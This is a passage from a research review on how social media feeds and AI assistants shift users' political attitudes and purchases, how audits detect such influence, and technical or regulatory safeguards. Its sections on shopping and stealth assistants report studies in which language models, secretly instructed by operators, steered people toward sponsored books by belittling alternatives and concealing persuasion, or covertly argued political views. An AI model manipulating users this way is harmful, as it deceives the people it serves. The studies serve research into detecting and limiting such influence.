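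Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely offer some support for this, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. According to Gauthier and colleagues, quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Quitting during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers set in advance.

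The X and Facebook results may also differ because the platforms had different owners, users and political content, or because the X study asked about current events, and views on those may be easier to change than party loyalty. The accounts people follow could explain Meta's null results, but nobody has tested this on Facebook. Testing it would require Facebook users who had never used the algorithm, and there are few of them.

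All these experiments also have the limitation that they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to see. Both arms of a randomised trial would see the changed supply, so comparing them could not reveal this effect.

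Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 to look for a different collective effect. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more. But the simulation assumed that politicians and outlets would have posted the same things, so it cannot test Clementson's argument.

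### Reordering a feed on purpose

The X study tested the feed the company was running at the time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues chose which way to shift the feed, which makes theirs the most direct test of deliberate steering by content. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

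In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension for ten days. Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension intercepted the posts X sent and passed them to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The feed was unchanged for the first three days, and the intervention ran for the next seven.

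There were two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the respective control groups, ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) and 2.5 degrees colder with more (0.2 to 4.8).

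Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts. Each shift equals about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The typical participant in the second experiment got only about five extra hostile posts a day, so an operator would not have to fill the feed with such posts to produce a shift of this size.

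Few participants could tell what had changed. 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The intervention had no measurable effect on how much people used the site, reposted or liked posts, though a study of this size could have missed a small one. On this evidence, an operator could shift how its users feel about their opponents without the users noticing or engaging much less.

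Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness in small surveys in the feed, but not in the survey the next day. They still felt colder towards the other party a day later, but nobody measured this after that.

An operator has advantages that the researchers lacked. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a technical guide to the method, explains that a browser extension works on posts the platform has already selected and cannot easily reach the full set of candidate posts. To add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. The extension also worked only on computers, while an operator controls the phone app too. But the study excluded people who saw hardly any politics on X and took place shortly before a presidential election, so the effect on the average user at a quieter time would probably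 be smaller. Feeling colder towards a party also does not necessarily change how someone votes.

### Six months instead of one week

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects persist in a longer trial. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Stray and colleagues used the same browser technique on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. All five used language-model classifiers to promote or insert content meant to ease hostility. One favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

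Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Adding news had the largest effect (0.044 SD), followed by promoting compassionate or reasoned posts and demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD). The pooled result was only just statistically significant, and affective polarisation was one of ten outcomes the team had planned to test. They found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

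Six months of reranking therefore did not produce a visibly larger change than one week had. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rankers and measures, but it does not support the idea that small daily nudges add up to a large change over time. The effect seems to last as long as the reranking continues. It is unknown whether it would persist afterward, because the final survey took place while the extension was still running.

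Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, and time on Facebook fell by about as much. An operator would lose very little of its users' attention by steering them in this way.

### Facebook's own experiments, and search

Platforms were running experiments like these on their own users long before outsiders could. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed Americans a message encouraging them to vote. The resulting paper, which called this a "61-million-person experiment", reported a small increase in turnout. In 2012 the company filtered some emotional posts out of the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week without telling them. Those users' own posts became very slightly more positive or negative to match what they had seen.

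In both experiments, the operator set out to change people and did so slightly. The voting message favoured no party, but a company that can guess its users' politics could show such a message only to supporters of one side. The emotion experiment had a tiny effect but caused a scandal because it was secret.

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found much larger effects with search results. They had undecided voters research the candidates on a mock search engine whose ranking favoured one candidate, and many participants moved towards that candidate. Most of the experiments were single sessions in which people relied on one source, often to learn about candidates they did not know. This makes them poor evidence of how far a real search engine moves voters who also have friends, newspapers and television, though they are good evidence that the order of results matters.

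### How an assistant steers a buyer

A ranked list can influence people only through which items it includes and their order. A shopping assistant also writes the descriptions. Its operator controls it through a system prompt, an instruction that the language model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. The operator can use this prompt to make the model favour certain products without specifying how it should do so in each conversation.

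*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript in which an assistant steers a customer between two books without lying about either. The assistant had secret instructions to promote Haruki Murakami's novel *Norwegian Wood* over his *Kafka on the Shore*. When the customer said he mostly read fantasy and crime, the assistant admitted that *Kafka* was closer to fantasy, then remarked on how exciting it is to try other genres. He said he was open to that, and the assistant praised his adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*.

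In the experiment, 528 people in the UK talked to this assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, for up to ten minutes and then said which of the two books they would buy. The prompt favoured one book for roughly half of them and the other book for the rest. Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have switched their choice if the assistant had promoted the other book. The experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison, but if the two prompts were equally persuasive, each changed the choice of about 18% of participants.

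The purchase was hypothetical, and the instructions said that the assistant worked for a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. Even so, 39% of participants did not notice any steering. Those who did notice it were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted book.

### A larger test with a real catalogue

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a more realistic task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 Americans who read ebooks each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books it showed them. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. Others talked to one of five leading language models, which either just placed sponsored books first or had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

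The last column of the table shows how well participants could identify the sponsored books afterwards. It gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
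| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first on the search page had no clear effect, because people chose them about as often as the 20% expected from random choice. What the assistant said did have an effect. When it was told to persuade, the 95% interval for the share choosing sponsored books was 56% to 66%. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. But the experiment may understate the effect of position, because each of the assistant's searches returned only five books. In a feed with thousands of candidates, a boost can determine whether people see an item at all.

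Hiding the persuasion reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 41 percentage points above chance to 21, but it also cut detection by almost half. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce that share.

The models steered readers toward sponsored books largely by presenting the other books less favorably. They added caveats to those books or described them blandly in a sentence or two. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Such tactics would make the steering harder to notice, since readers have little reason to be suspicious of a dull description.

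It is less clear whether people came to *want* the sponsored books. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive assistant kept it about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But more than 60% of every group took the dollar, so most people were not very attached to their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The experiment took about eleven minutes, so it cannot show whether any new preference lasted.

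*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged it. The tests involved no customers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Tang and others in which 179 participants often failed to recognise adverts in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred the replies with undisclosed adverts.

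Outside the laboratory, the observed effects of a recommendation are smaller. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people who had agreed to share their browsing and chatbot conversations. After an assistant recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the chance of her searching for it within a week rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the chance of her visiting its product page at a retailer rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. As far as anyone knows, the assistants were not promoting the brands on purpose. The study had no random assignment, and its authors work for a company that sells marketing analysis, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

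### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A shopping assistant can try to persuade in every conversation because the shopper brings up the topic, but an operator with a political aim has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant throughout. At the end, some voters in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

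The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert treatment, which moved them by 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07).

This is partly because the assistant had few opportunities to persuade people. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three of a typical person's conversations over the whole period, and for 40% of people it never came up. If the assistant influenced only the other 60%, the effect among them was about 0.057 SD (0.034 / 0.60), still far below 0.36. The covert arguments were also brief, because the instructions allowed the assistant to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation.

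The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side test, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, about 0.22 SD would remain after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect. The side test is also some of the best evidence here that a change can last for weeks.

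Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to achieve much, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. That seems right for an assistant that waits for users to raise a subject, but an operator also decides what the home page shows. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions to ask, and three weeks later 60% had encountered it. They showed every group the same prompts, so the prompts didn't look like persuasion. A company that ran both a feed and an assistant could use the feed to start the conversations it wanted.

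### What a small shift does in a close election

Suppose 10 million people vote, and candidate A would otherwise beat candidate B by 5,020,000 to 4,980,000. A platform reaches 3 million of these voters, and its feed causes a net 1% of them to switch from A to B. That moves 30,000 votes, and B wins by 20,000. Just over 20,000 switchers, or about 0.7% of the voters reached, would have been enough for B to win.

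The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the 1% is a change in votes. The X experiment found a change of 0.12 standard deviations in attitudes and no change in partisanship, and attitudes don't convert into votes at a fixed rate. The effect also appeared only among people who switched the algorithm on. If they are 24% of users, as in the sample, then 1% of them is 7,200 people, too few to change this result. Some of those people would have voted for the conservative candidate anyway.

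Such calculations also tend to multiply the central estimate and ignore its uncertainty. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a ballot on basic income, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Across 3 million users, that interval runs from a loss of 48,000 votes to a gain of 111,000 for the side being promoted. The shift would also have to last until polling day despite the other side's efforts.

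The same uncertainty makes it hard to rule out an effect large enough to decide an election. By the rule of thumb used earlier for click rates, reliably detecting a 1-point change in an evenly split vote takes about 40,000 people in each group. The largest independent experiment described here had 9,386 people in total, so even if it had found no effect on voting, it could have missed one large enough to swing the imaginary election. A large platform can run a large enough trial at any time, and Facebook ran one with 61 million people in 2010.

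## Detecting manipulation from outside

An operator can measure its influence on users by running an experiment on them. Outsiders usually see only the finished feed, and only on accounts they run themselves or on the screens of people who agree to share it. Their audits record what a recommender shows and to whom, and compare this with a baseline. Several audits of X have found that its algorithm favours hostile posts and right-leaning ones, but none could show that anyone at the company had ordered this.

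### Test accounts that follow and watch

The simplest audit uses test accounts, often called sock puppets. Researchers choose whom each account follows and how it behaves, then compare its algorithmic feed with its chronological one. Because both feeds belong to the same account, differences between users can't explain differences between the feeds.

For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) set up 20 Twitter accounts around the 2022 American midterm elections. Each account began by following one candidate from five close Senate races. Twice a day, it followed about six more people, drawn either from those its existing contacts had retweeted or from Twitter's suggestions. Twitter restricted two accounts, leaving 18 for the analysis.

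The algorithmic feed leaned slightly further right than the chronological one, whether an account followed mostly left-wing people, mostly right-wing people or a mixture. The politics of the people an account followed mattered more than the algorithm. The algorithm also showed less election content to the left-leaning accounts and more tweets about false or misleading election stories to the others.

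These test accounts never liked, shared or answered anything. This isolates how the recommender uses a list of followed accounts, but it leaves out the clicks that a feed mostly learns from. Duskin and colleagues point out that the less active three quarters of Twitter's users post nothing in a typical month, but those users still like posts and open links, which the test accounts did not do.

### AI agents that react to posts

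Researchers can fill this gap by using a language model to choose how a test account reacts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of American political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. GPT-4o read the text of each post along with the account's persona, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Each account had four short sessions a day on the "For You" feed and four on the chronological one.

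The measure is the amplification ratio, *r*₁/*r*₀ − 1, where *r*₁ is the share of some kind of post in the algorithmic feed and *r*₀ is its share in the chronological feed.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Amplification (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
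| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |

The increase in toxic posts is 1.5 in every hundred posts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for click rates, a user would have to classify about 3,000 posts from each feed to detect it reliably, so hardly anyone could notice it unaided.

The average also combines very different results for left-leaning and right-leaning users. Amplification of toxic posts was 80.3% for accounts with left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts gained by similar amounts in both groups. Left-leaning posts gained nothing even among left-leaning accounts, and fell by 17% among right-leaning ones. A feed that simply gave people more of what they agree with would not produce this pattern.

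Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that some accounts displayed, without changing the agent's instructions. Averaged over all personas, this had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But within single personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss an operator that pushes different groups of users in opposite directions.

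The agents' behaviour is artificial, since all the accounts were new and their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. To avoid detection, the researchers added pauses and matched each account's internet address to its supposed location. An operator that recognised test accounts could show them a cleaner feed than its real users get, though there is no evidence that X did so. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its data come from a ranking system that X has since replaced.

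### Feeds from real users

In a data donation study, volunteers install a browser extension that saves what the platform shows them, so the data reflect real users' histories. Researchers compare the saved content with the volunteers' chronological feeds or survey answers.

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected both X feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a questionnaire to score each user on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and scored the posts on the same values. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values. But among the posts available, the algorithm was more likely to amplify those that clashed with the user's values.

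The researchers trace this mismatch to replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often used them to argue with posts they disliked, and X's algorithm seems to have learned more from replies than from reactions that were more common. The mismatch was greater for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, the first author, told 404 Media that he does not know why. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be quicker to argue.

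The study only observed people, so it can't prove that their replies caused the mismatch. The agent audit partly tests this. Its agents could not reply, yet the left-leaning ones still saw far more toxic posts, so a user's own angry replies can't be the whole explanation. X may have learned from the replies of similar users, or from the agents opening reply threads.

Researchers can also ask users which posts they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological one overall, and were less likely to prefer the political tweets it picked.

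Donated feeds come from volunteers, who may differ from other users. The feeds also contain only what the platform chose to show, so they provide no evidence when the operator leaves a stranger's post out of the candidate set.

### The 2025 German election

For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) set up two test accounts that differed only in name and gender. Both followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. The researchers saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour from 3 to 31 January 2025.

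Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the posts by German politicians that month, but their posts made up 37.9% of the politicians' posts that appeared in the "For You" feed. The governing Social Democrats wrote 12.5% of the posts and accounted for 1% of those in the feed.

The apparent size of the AfD's advantage depends on the baseline. The party's share of the feed was 2.5 times its share of the posts written, 3 times its share of the accounts followed (8 of 64), and 1.8 times its 20.8% share of the vote in February. None of these baselines is obviously correct, because a party can raise its share of posts by posting more, and operators have no duty to make a feed match an election result.

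AfD posts also drew more likes and retweets than those of other parties. To allow for this, Prama and colleagues built a model that estimated how often a post appeared in the feed from its likes, replies, views and similar figures, then added the author's party. For each user, an AfD post appeared in the feed an estimated 1.09 more times than those figures predicted. But the model explained only 7% of the variation between posts, and 6% without the parties, so factors it left out could account for the gap.

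BSW, a left-wing populist party, had the largest unexplained advantage, at 3.97 extra appearances per post, even though X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported the AfD from 20 December. This counts against a simple explanation based on Musk's politics. If such a figure proved a secret boost, it would suggest that X had boosted BSW more than the AfD.

### Three innocent explanations

A feed can tilt toward a party because of the supply of posts, even if the algorithm ignores party. Suppose that 10% of the posts from accounts a user follows support some party, as do 30% of the posts from strangers. Prama and colleagues report that only a fifth of the "For You" feed comes from followed accounts. If the feed drew its posts at random from the two pools in that proportion, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26% of them would support the party. Compared with the 10% in the chronological feed, the algorithm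 would appear to have multiplied the party's presence by 2.6. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the agent audit has the same limitation.

Ranking by engagement can also favour some sources over others. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on tweets about the 2024 American election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for those linking to unreliable sites and 46.4% for those linking to reliable ones. Because the formula adds up all predicted reactions, likes and retweets can compensate for missing replies. In the simulation, this gave unreliable sites more exposure than a rule that also required replies, and changing the weights did little to reduce that exposure. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, although research has found that people often use them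 to quarrel. Still, their simulation shows how a formula that does not include reliability can favour unreliable sources.

The choice of baseline is the remaining explanation, as the three figures for the AfD illustrate.

Adjusting for engagement can hide part of a secret boost, because the boost itself creates engagement. Suppose 1% of viewers like a post, and the operator doubles its audience from 1,000 to 2,000, so its likes rise from 10 to 20. An analyst who adjusts for the number of likes will attribute part of the larger audience to the post's popularity and underestimate the boost.

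### What would reveal a deliberate boost

Some outside evidence can narrow the possible explanations for a post's reach. A popular post should keep earning reactions as its audience grows. If one party's posts reach unusually many people but a smaller share of those people react, popularity is a poor explanation. Outsiders can also examine a post's first few hundred views, when few people have reacted to it, although a ranking model can still predict reactions from the author's record.

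A stronger test would randomly assign identical posts to matched accounts, some of them in a group the operator might favour. A consistent difference in reach would then come from the account rather than the text. However, researchers would have to publish political posts on a live network, and they could not imitate a famous politician with millions of followers.

If an operator starts favoring certain posts overnight, the date of the change can help outsiders detect it. Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, looked for such a sudden change in 2024 and found that views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July. But the endorsement was itself major news, as a commenter on Slashdot objected, so more people would have sought out his posts anyway.

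The company holds the decisive records. With a log of the candidate set, the predicted reactions and the final scores, an auditor could recompute each score from the published formula. If the final scores of one party's posts were consistently 1.3 times the recomputed scores, the auditor would have found a boost. The log would also show which posts the system had dropped before ranking.

Even this would not reveal the motive, since a multiplier might be left over from a forgotten experiment. To establish intent, an auditor would need the instruction that introduced it, or evidence that managers saw its political effect and chose to keep it. The account of Musk's boosted posts in 2023 was persuasive because it came with documents and witnesses, which feed data could not have replaced.

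### How hard it is to leave a genre

Audits of feeds measure what people see. In 2019, Rakova and Chowdhury proposed barrier-to-exit, a measure that is closer to preference change. It estimates how much user activity it takes before a system registers that the user has lost interest in a category. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon's book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

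The calculation begins with a score for each category in each period:

*c* = Σ *m* · *r*

Here *r* is the user's rating of a book and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits the category. Two pure thrillers rated 5 and 4 give a thriller score of 9. The method then sets an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the average of the user's recent scores. A user has changed her preference if her score for a category falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between.

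If the thresholds stay at 10 and 2 and a reader's thriller scores are 12, 8, 6, 3 and 1, her barrier is 8 + 6 + 3 = 17. If her scores were 12, 6 and 1, it would be 6.

Only 50,626 of about 15 million users had rated enough books and changed in this way. After adjustment for how many books they had rated, the barrier among these users grew by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to 43% over 20 years.

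Rystrøm concludes that changing preferences became harder for these users, but says the study does not provide a "smoking gun". The data do not include recommendations, browsing or unrated purchases, and the study has no comparison group that bought books without Amazon's recommender. The barrier score also rises if customers become more generous with stars. If every rating rose by 5%, the score would also rise by 5%, even if the recommender had not changed.

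Barrier-to-exit is also flawed as evidence of manipulation because it can be calculated only for people who eventually left a category. If a recommender were so effective that nobody ever gave up thrillers, its barrier-to-exit for thrillers could not be calculated.

### What X has published

Published code seems to avoid these problems. According to PPC Land, Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to release all the code that determines which posts and adverts X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks. X released code on 20 January, but its introduction to the repository describes the contents more narrowly, as the "core recommendation system".

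The January release lacked both the scoring weights, such as the 0.5 for a like, and the parameters that the ranking model learned in training, two kinds of numbers that people often confuse. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai found that the weights were in a module that X had not published. X also left out the training data. Updates were due every four weeks, but by early August, after seven of those intervals, the main addition was a version released on 15 May. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* (2026) reports that that version still omitted thresholds, age limits for posts and some service components.

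The 13 August release, which added the weights and filters, was 10 to 15 times larger and also included the model's configuration. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker and the scorer themselves. They would still need realistic histories and candidate posts, which X holds. The code also leaves Grox's exact role in the live feed unclear.

The weights help auditors, as a dispute about ragebait illustrates. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' study by saying that X had recently given its reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which makes the weight 20, or four times as large. Bier gave no data for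 the effect on ragebait, and auditors can't confirm it from the code.

The code also contains a rule that removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it, so a reader can see both the rule and the stated reason for it. Other features are present but switched off, including one that would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new users. An operator could switch such a feature on without changing much code.

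Published weights also go out of date. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet in 2023. Li and Gao give a ratio of 13.5 for the same year and 5 for August 2026. The two 2023 figures probably differ because Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it.

In January, Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at Leibniz-HBI, argued that X's biases are now hidden in the trained model. He said Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour the right, because populist and right-wing accounts attract more of the reactions that raise a post's score in the model. Publishing the weights does not answer this criticism. If Wiedemann is right, an auditor could read every line of the code and find no political instruction. Testing his claim would mean running the live model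 on comparable posts from left and right.

X also has a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has put labels on their account or posts. If a user's reach has fallen, a label is evidence of a penalty. A file without labels is weaker evidence that X hasn't reduced their reach, because X can rank a post lower without labelling it if it predicts little reaction, and because X itself produces the file.

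None of this establishes that X's servers run the published code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk pledged on 15 July to let outside reviewers check this. In *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, Hutchinson (2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography could answer the question of which model is running without a visit from reviewers. Daniel Kang and co-workers proposed in 2023 that Twitter use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a feed, it would work roughly as follows:

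1. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's secret parameters. It can't later substitute other parameters without failing the check.
2. The system ranks a user's feed as usual.
3. The operator converts the calculation into a long list of equations and computes a proof that the committed parameters, applied to these inputs, give exactly this ranking.
4. The user or an auditor checks the proof, usually in far less time than it took to produce, and learns nothing else about the parameters.

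The third step takes the most computing. Proving a neural network's output can easily take thousands of times as much computing as producing it. If ranking a feed took a tenth of a second and the proof needed 10,000 times as much work, proving one feed would occupy the same hardware for about 17 minutes.

Spot checks would reduce the cost of the proofs. The operator would cryptographically commit to each feed and its inputs when serving the feed, and an auditor would later demand proofs for a few feeds chosen at random. If the operator had used a different model for 1% of feeds, 300 checks would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of those feeds.

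A valid proof shows only that the operator followed the rule it had committed to. The rule could multiply the scores of the owner's posts by 1,000, and every proof would still pass. The operator could also delete posts before they reached the ranker and still give a valid proof for the rest. To detect this, the proof would also have to cover the candidate search, the filters and the stored posts.

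A later system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) goes further by letting an outsider choose a test, such as whether scores change when the author changes. The operator then proves the result while keeping the model secret. They demonstrated it on simple recommenders, much smaller than X's. Someone still has to decide which results count as fair.

### A test for regulators

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021), Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah proposed a way to turn that decision into a statistical test. The regulator writes a rule that two feeds should not lead a reader to different conclusions. One might be the feed a user gets, and the other the feed she would have got under a baseline. In later work with Aleksander Madry, they suggested a baseline without algorithmic filtering, such as a chronological feed. The auditor needs both feeds but no access to the model.

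The test is whether a hypothetical reader who extracts as much information as possible from each feed would form two sets of beliefs that differ by more than chance would allow. If even this reader could not tell the feeds apart, the filtering should not lead an ordinary reader to different conclusions.

In the simplest case, the auditor takes *m* posts from each feed and records one feature, such as whether a post is political. If the shares are *p*₁ and *p*₀, with average *p*, the auditor calculates

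*T* = *m*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

The platform fails if *T* exceeds 3.84, a limit that fails an innocent platform about 5% of the time. In the agent audit, political posts made up 43.4% of the algorithmic feed and 38.0% of the chronological one. At those rates, the platform would pass with 400 posts from each feed, where *T* is about 2.4, but fail with 1,000 from each, where *T* is about 6.0. A regulator therefore has to fix the sample size and a tolerated difference in advance, since with 100,000 posts from each feed, a gap of half a percentage point would be enough to fail a platform. Posts in a feed also tend to cluster around the day's news, so the real rate of false alarms would be higher than 5%.

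Cen and Shah also asked how much engagement the platform would lose by complying. They found conditions under which the loss is small, because many different selections of posts can satisfy the rule and the platform can choose the most engaging of them. A diverse supply of content makes this easier.

A regulator can apply the test without knowing why the feeds differ, so it doesn't have to search for incriminating emails. But the test treats a secret boost and a harmless side effect of engagement alike. It also makes the baseline part of the law. A party could double its posts to raise its share of a chronological baseline, and a platform required to stay close to that baseline would then have to show users more of that party's posts.

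## Limits built into the recommender

An audit finds a problem only after users have seen the feed. An operator that does not want to change its users' preferences can act earlier, by training its ranking system in a way that reduces the incentive to change them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for systems that learn to influence people without being designed to. The simplest needs only click logs. Others require the operator to estimate what users want, what they would have wanted without the recommender, or what they wish they wanted.

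### Training for the next click

The simplest safeguard is a short horizon. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the incentive to give up clicks now to gain more later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with an imaginary user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy post it shows him, but that post converts him, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy posts breaks even after two posts and comes out ahead from the third. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead therefore gains nothing by starting.

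Some kinds of influence increase engagement immediately, however, and a short horizon encourages them. Suppose an ordinary headline gets a click with probability 0.5. A misleading one gets a click with probability 0.6 but disappoints the user, so the probability of a click on the next post falls to 0.3. Two ordinary headlines get 1.0 expected clicks, while a misleading headline and the post after it get 0.9, but a system that counts only the next click picks the misleading one. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

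A short horizon also rules out slow influence that users want, such as teaching a difficult subject in stages. It also applies only to training, and Krueger and colleagues showed that choosing among short-sighted systems by their longer-run results can bring the incentive back. An operator that relied on this safeguard would therefore also have to stop picking the version of its ranker that performed best over a month, which is probably harder to give up than long-horizon training.

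### Penalising distance from a baseline

An operator can keep a long horizon and make it costly for the system to change the user. The system then maximises

*J* = *G* − λ*D*

where *G* is the discounted return from clicks, *D* is the distance between the user's preferences under the recommender and some baseline, and λ sets the price of each unit of distance.

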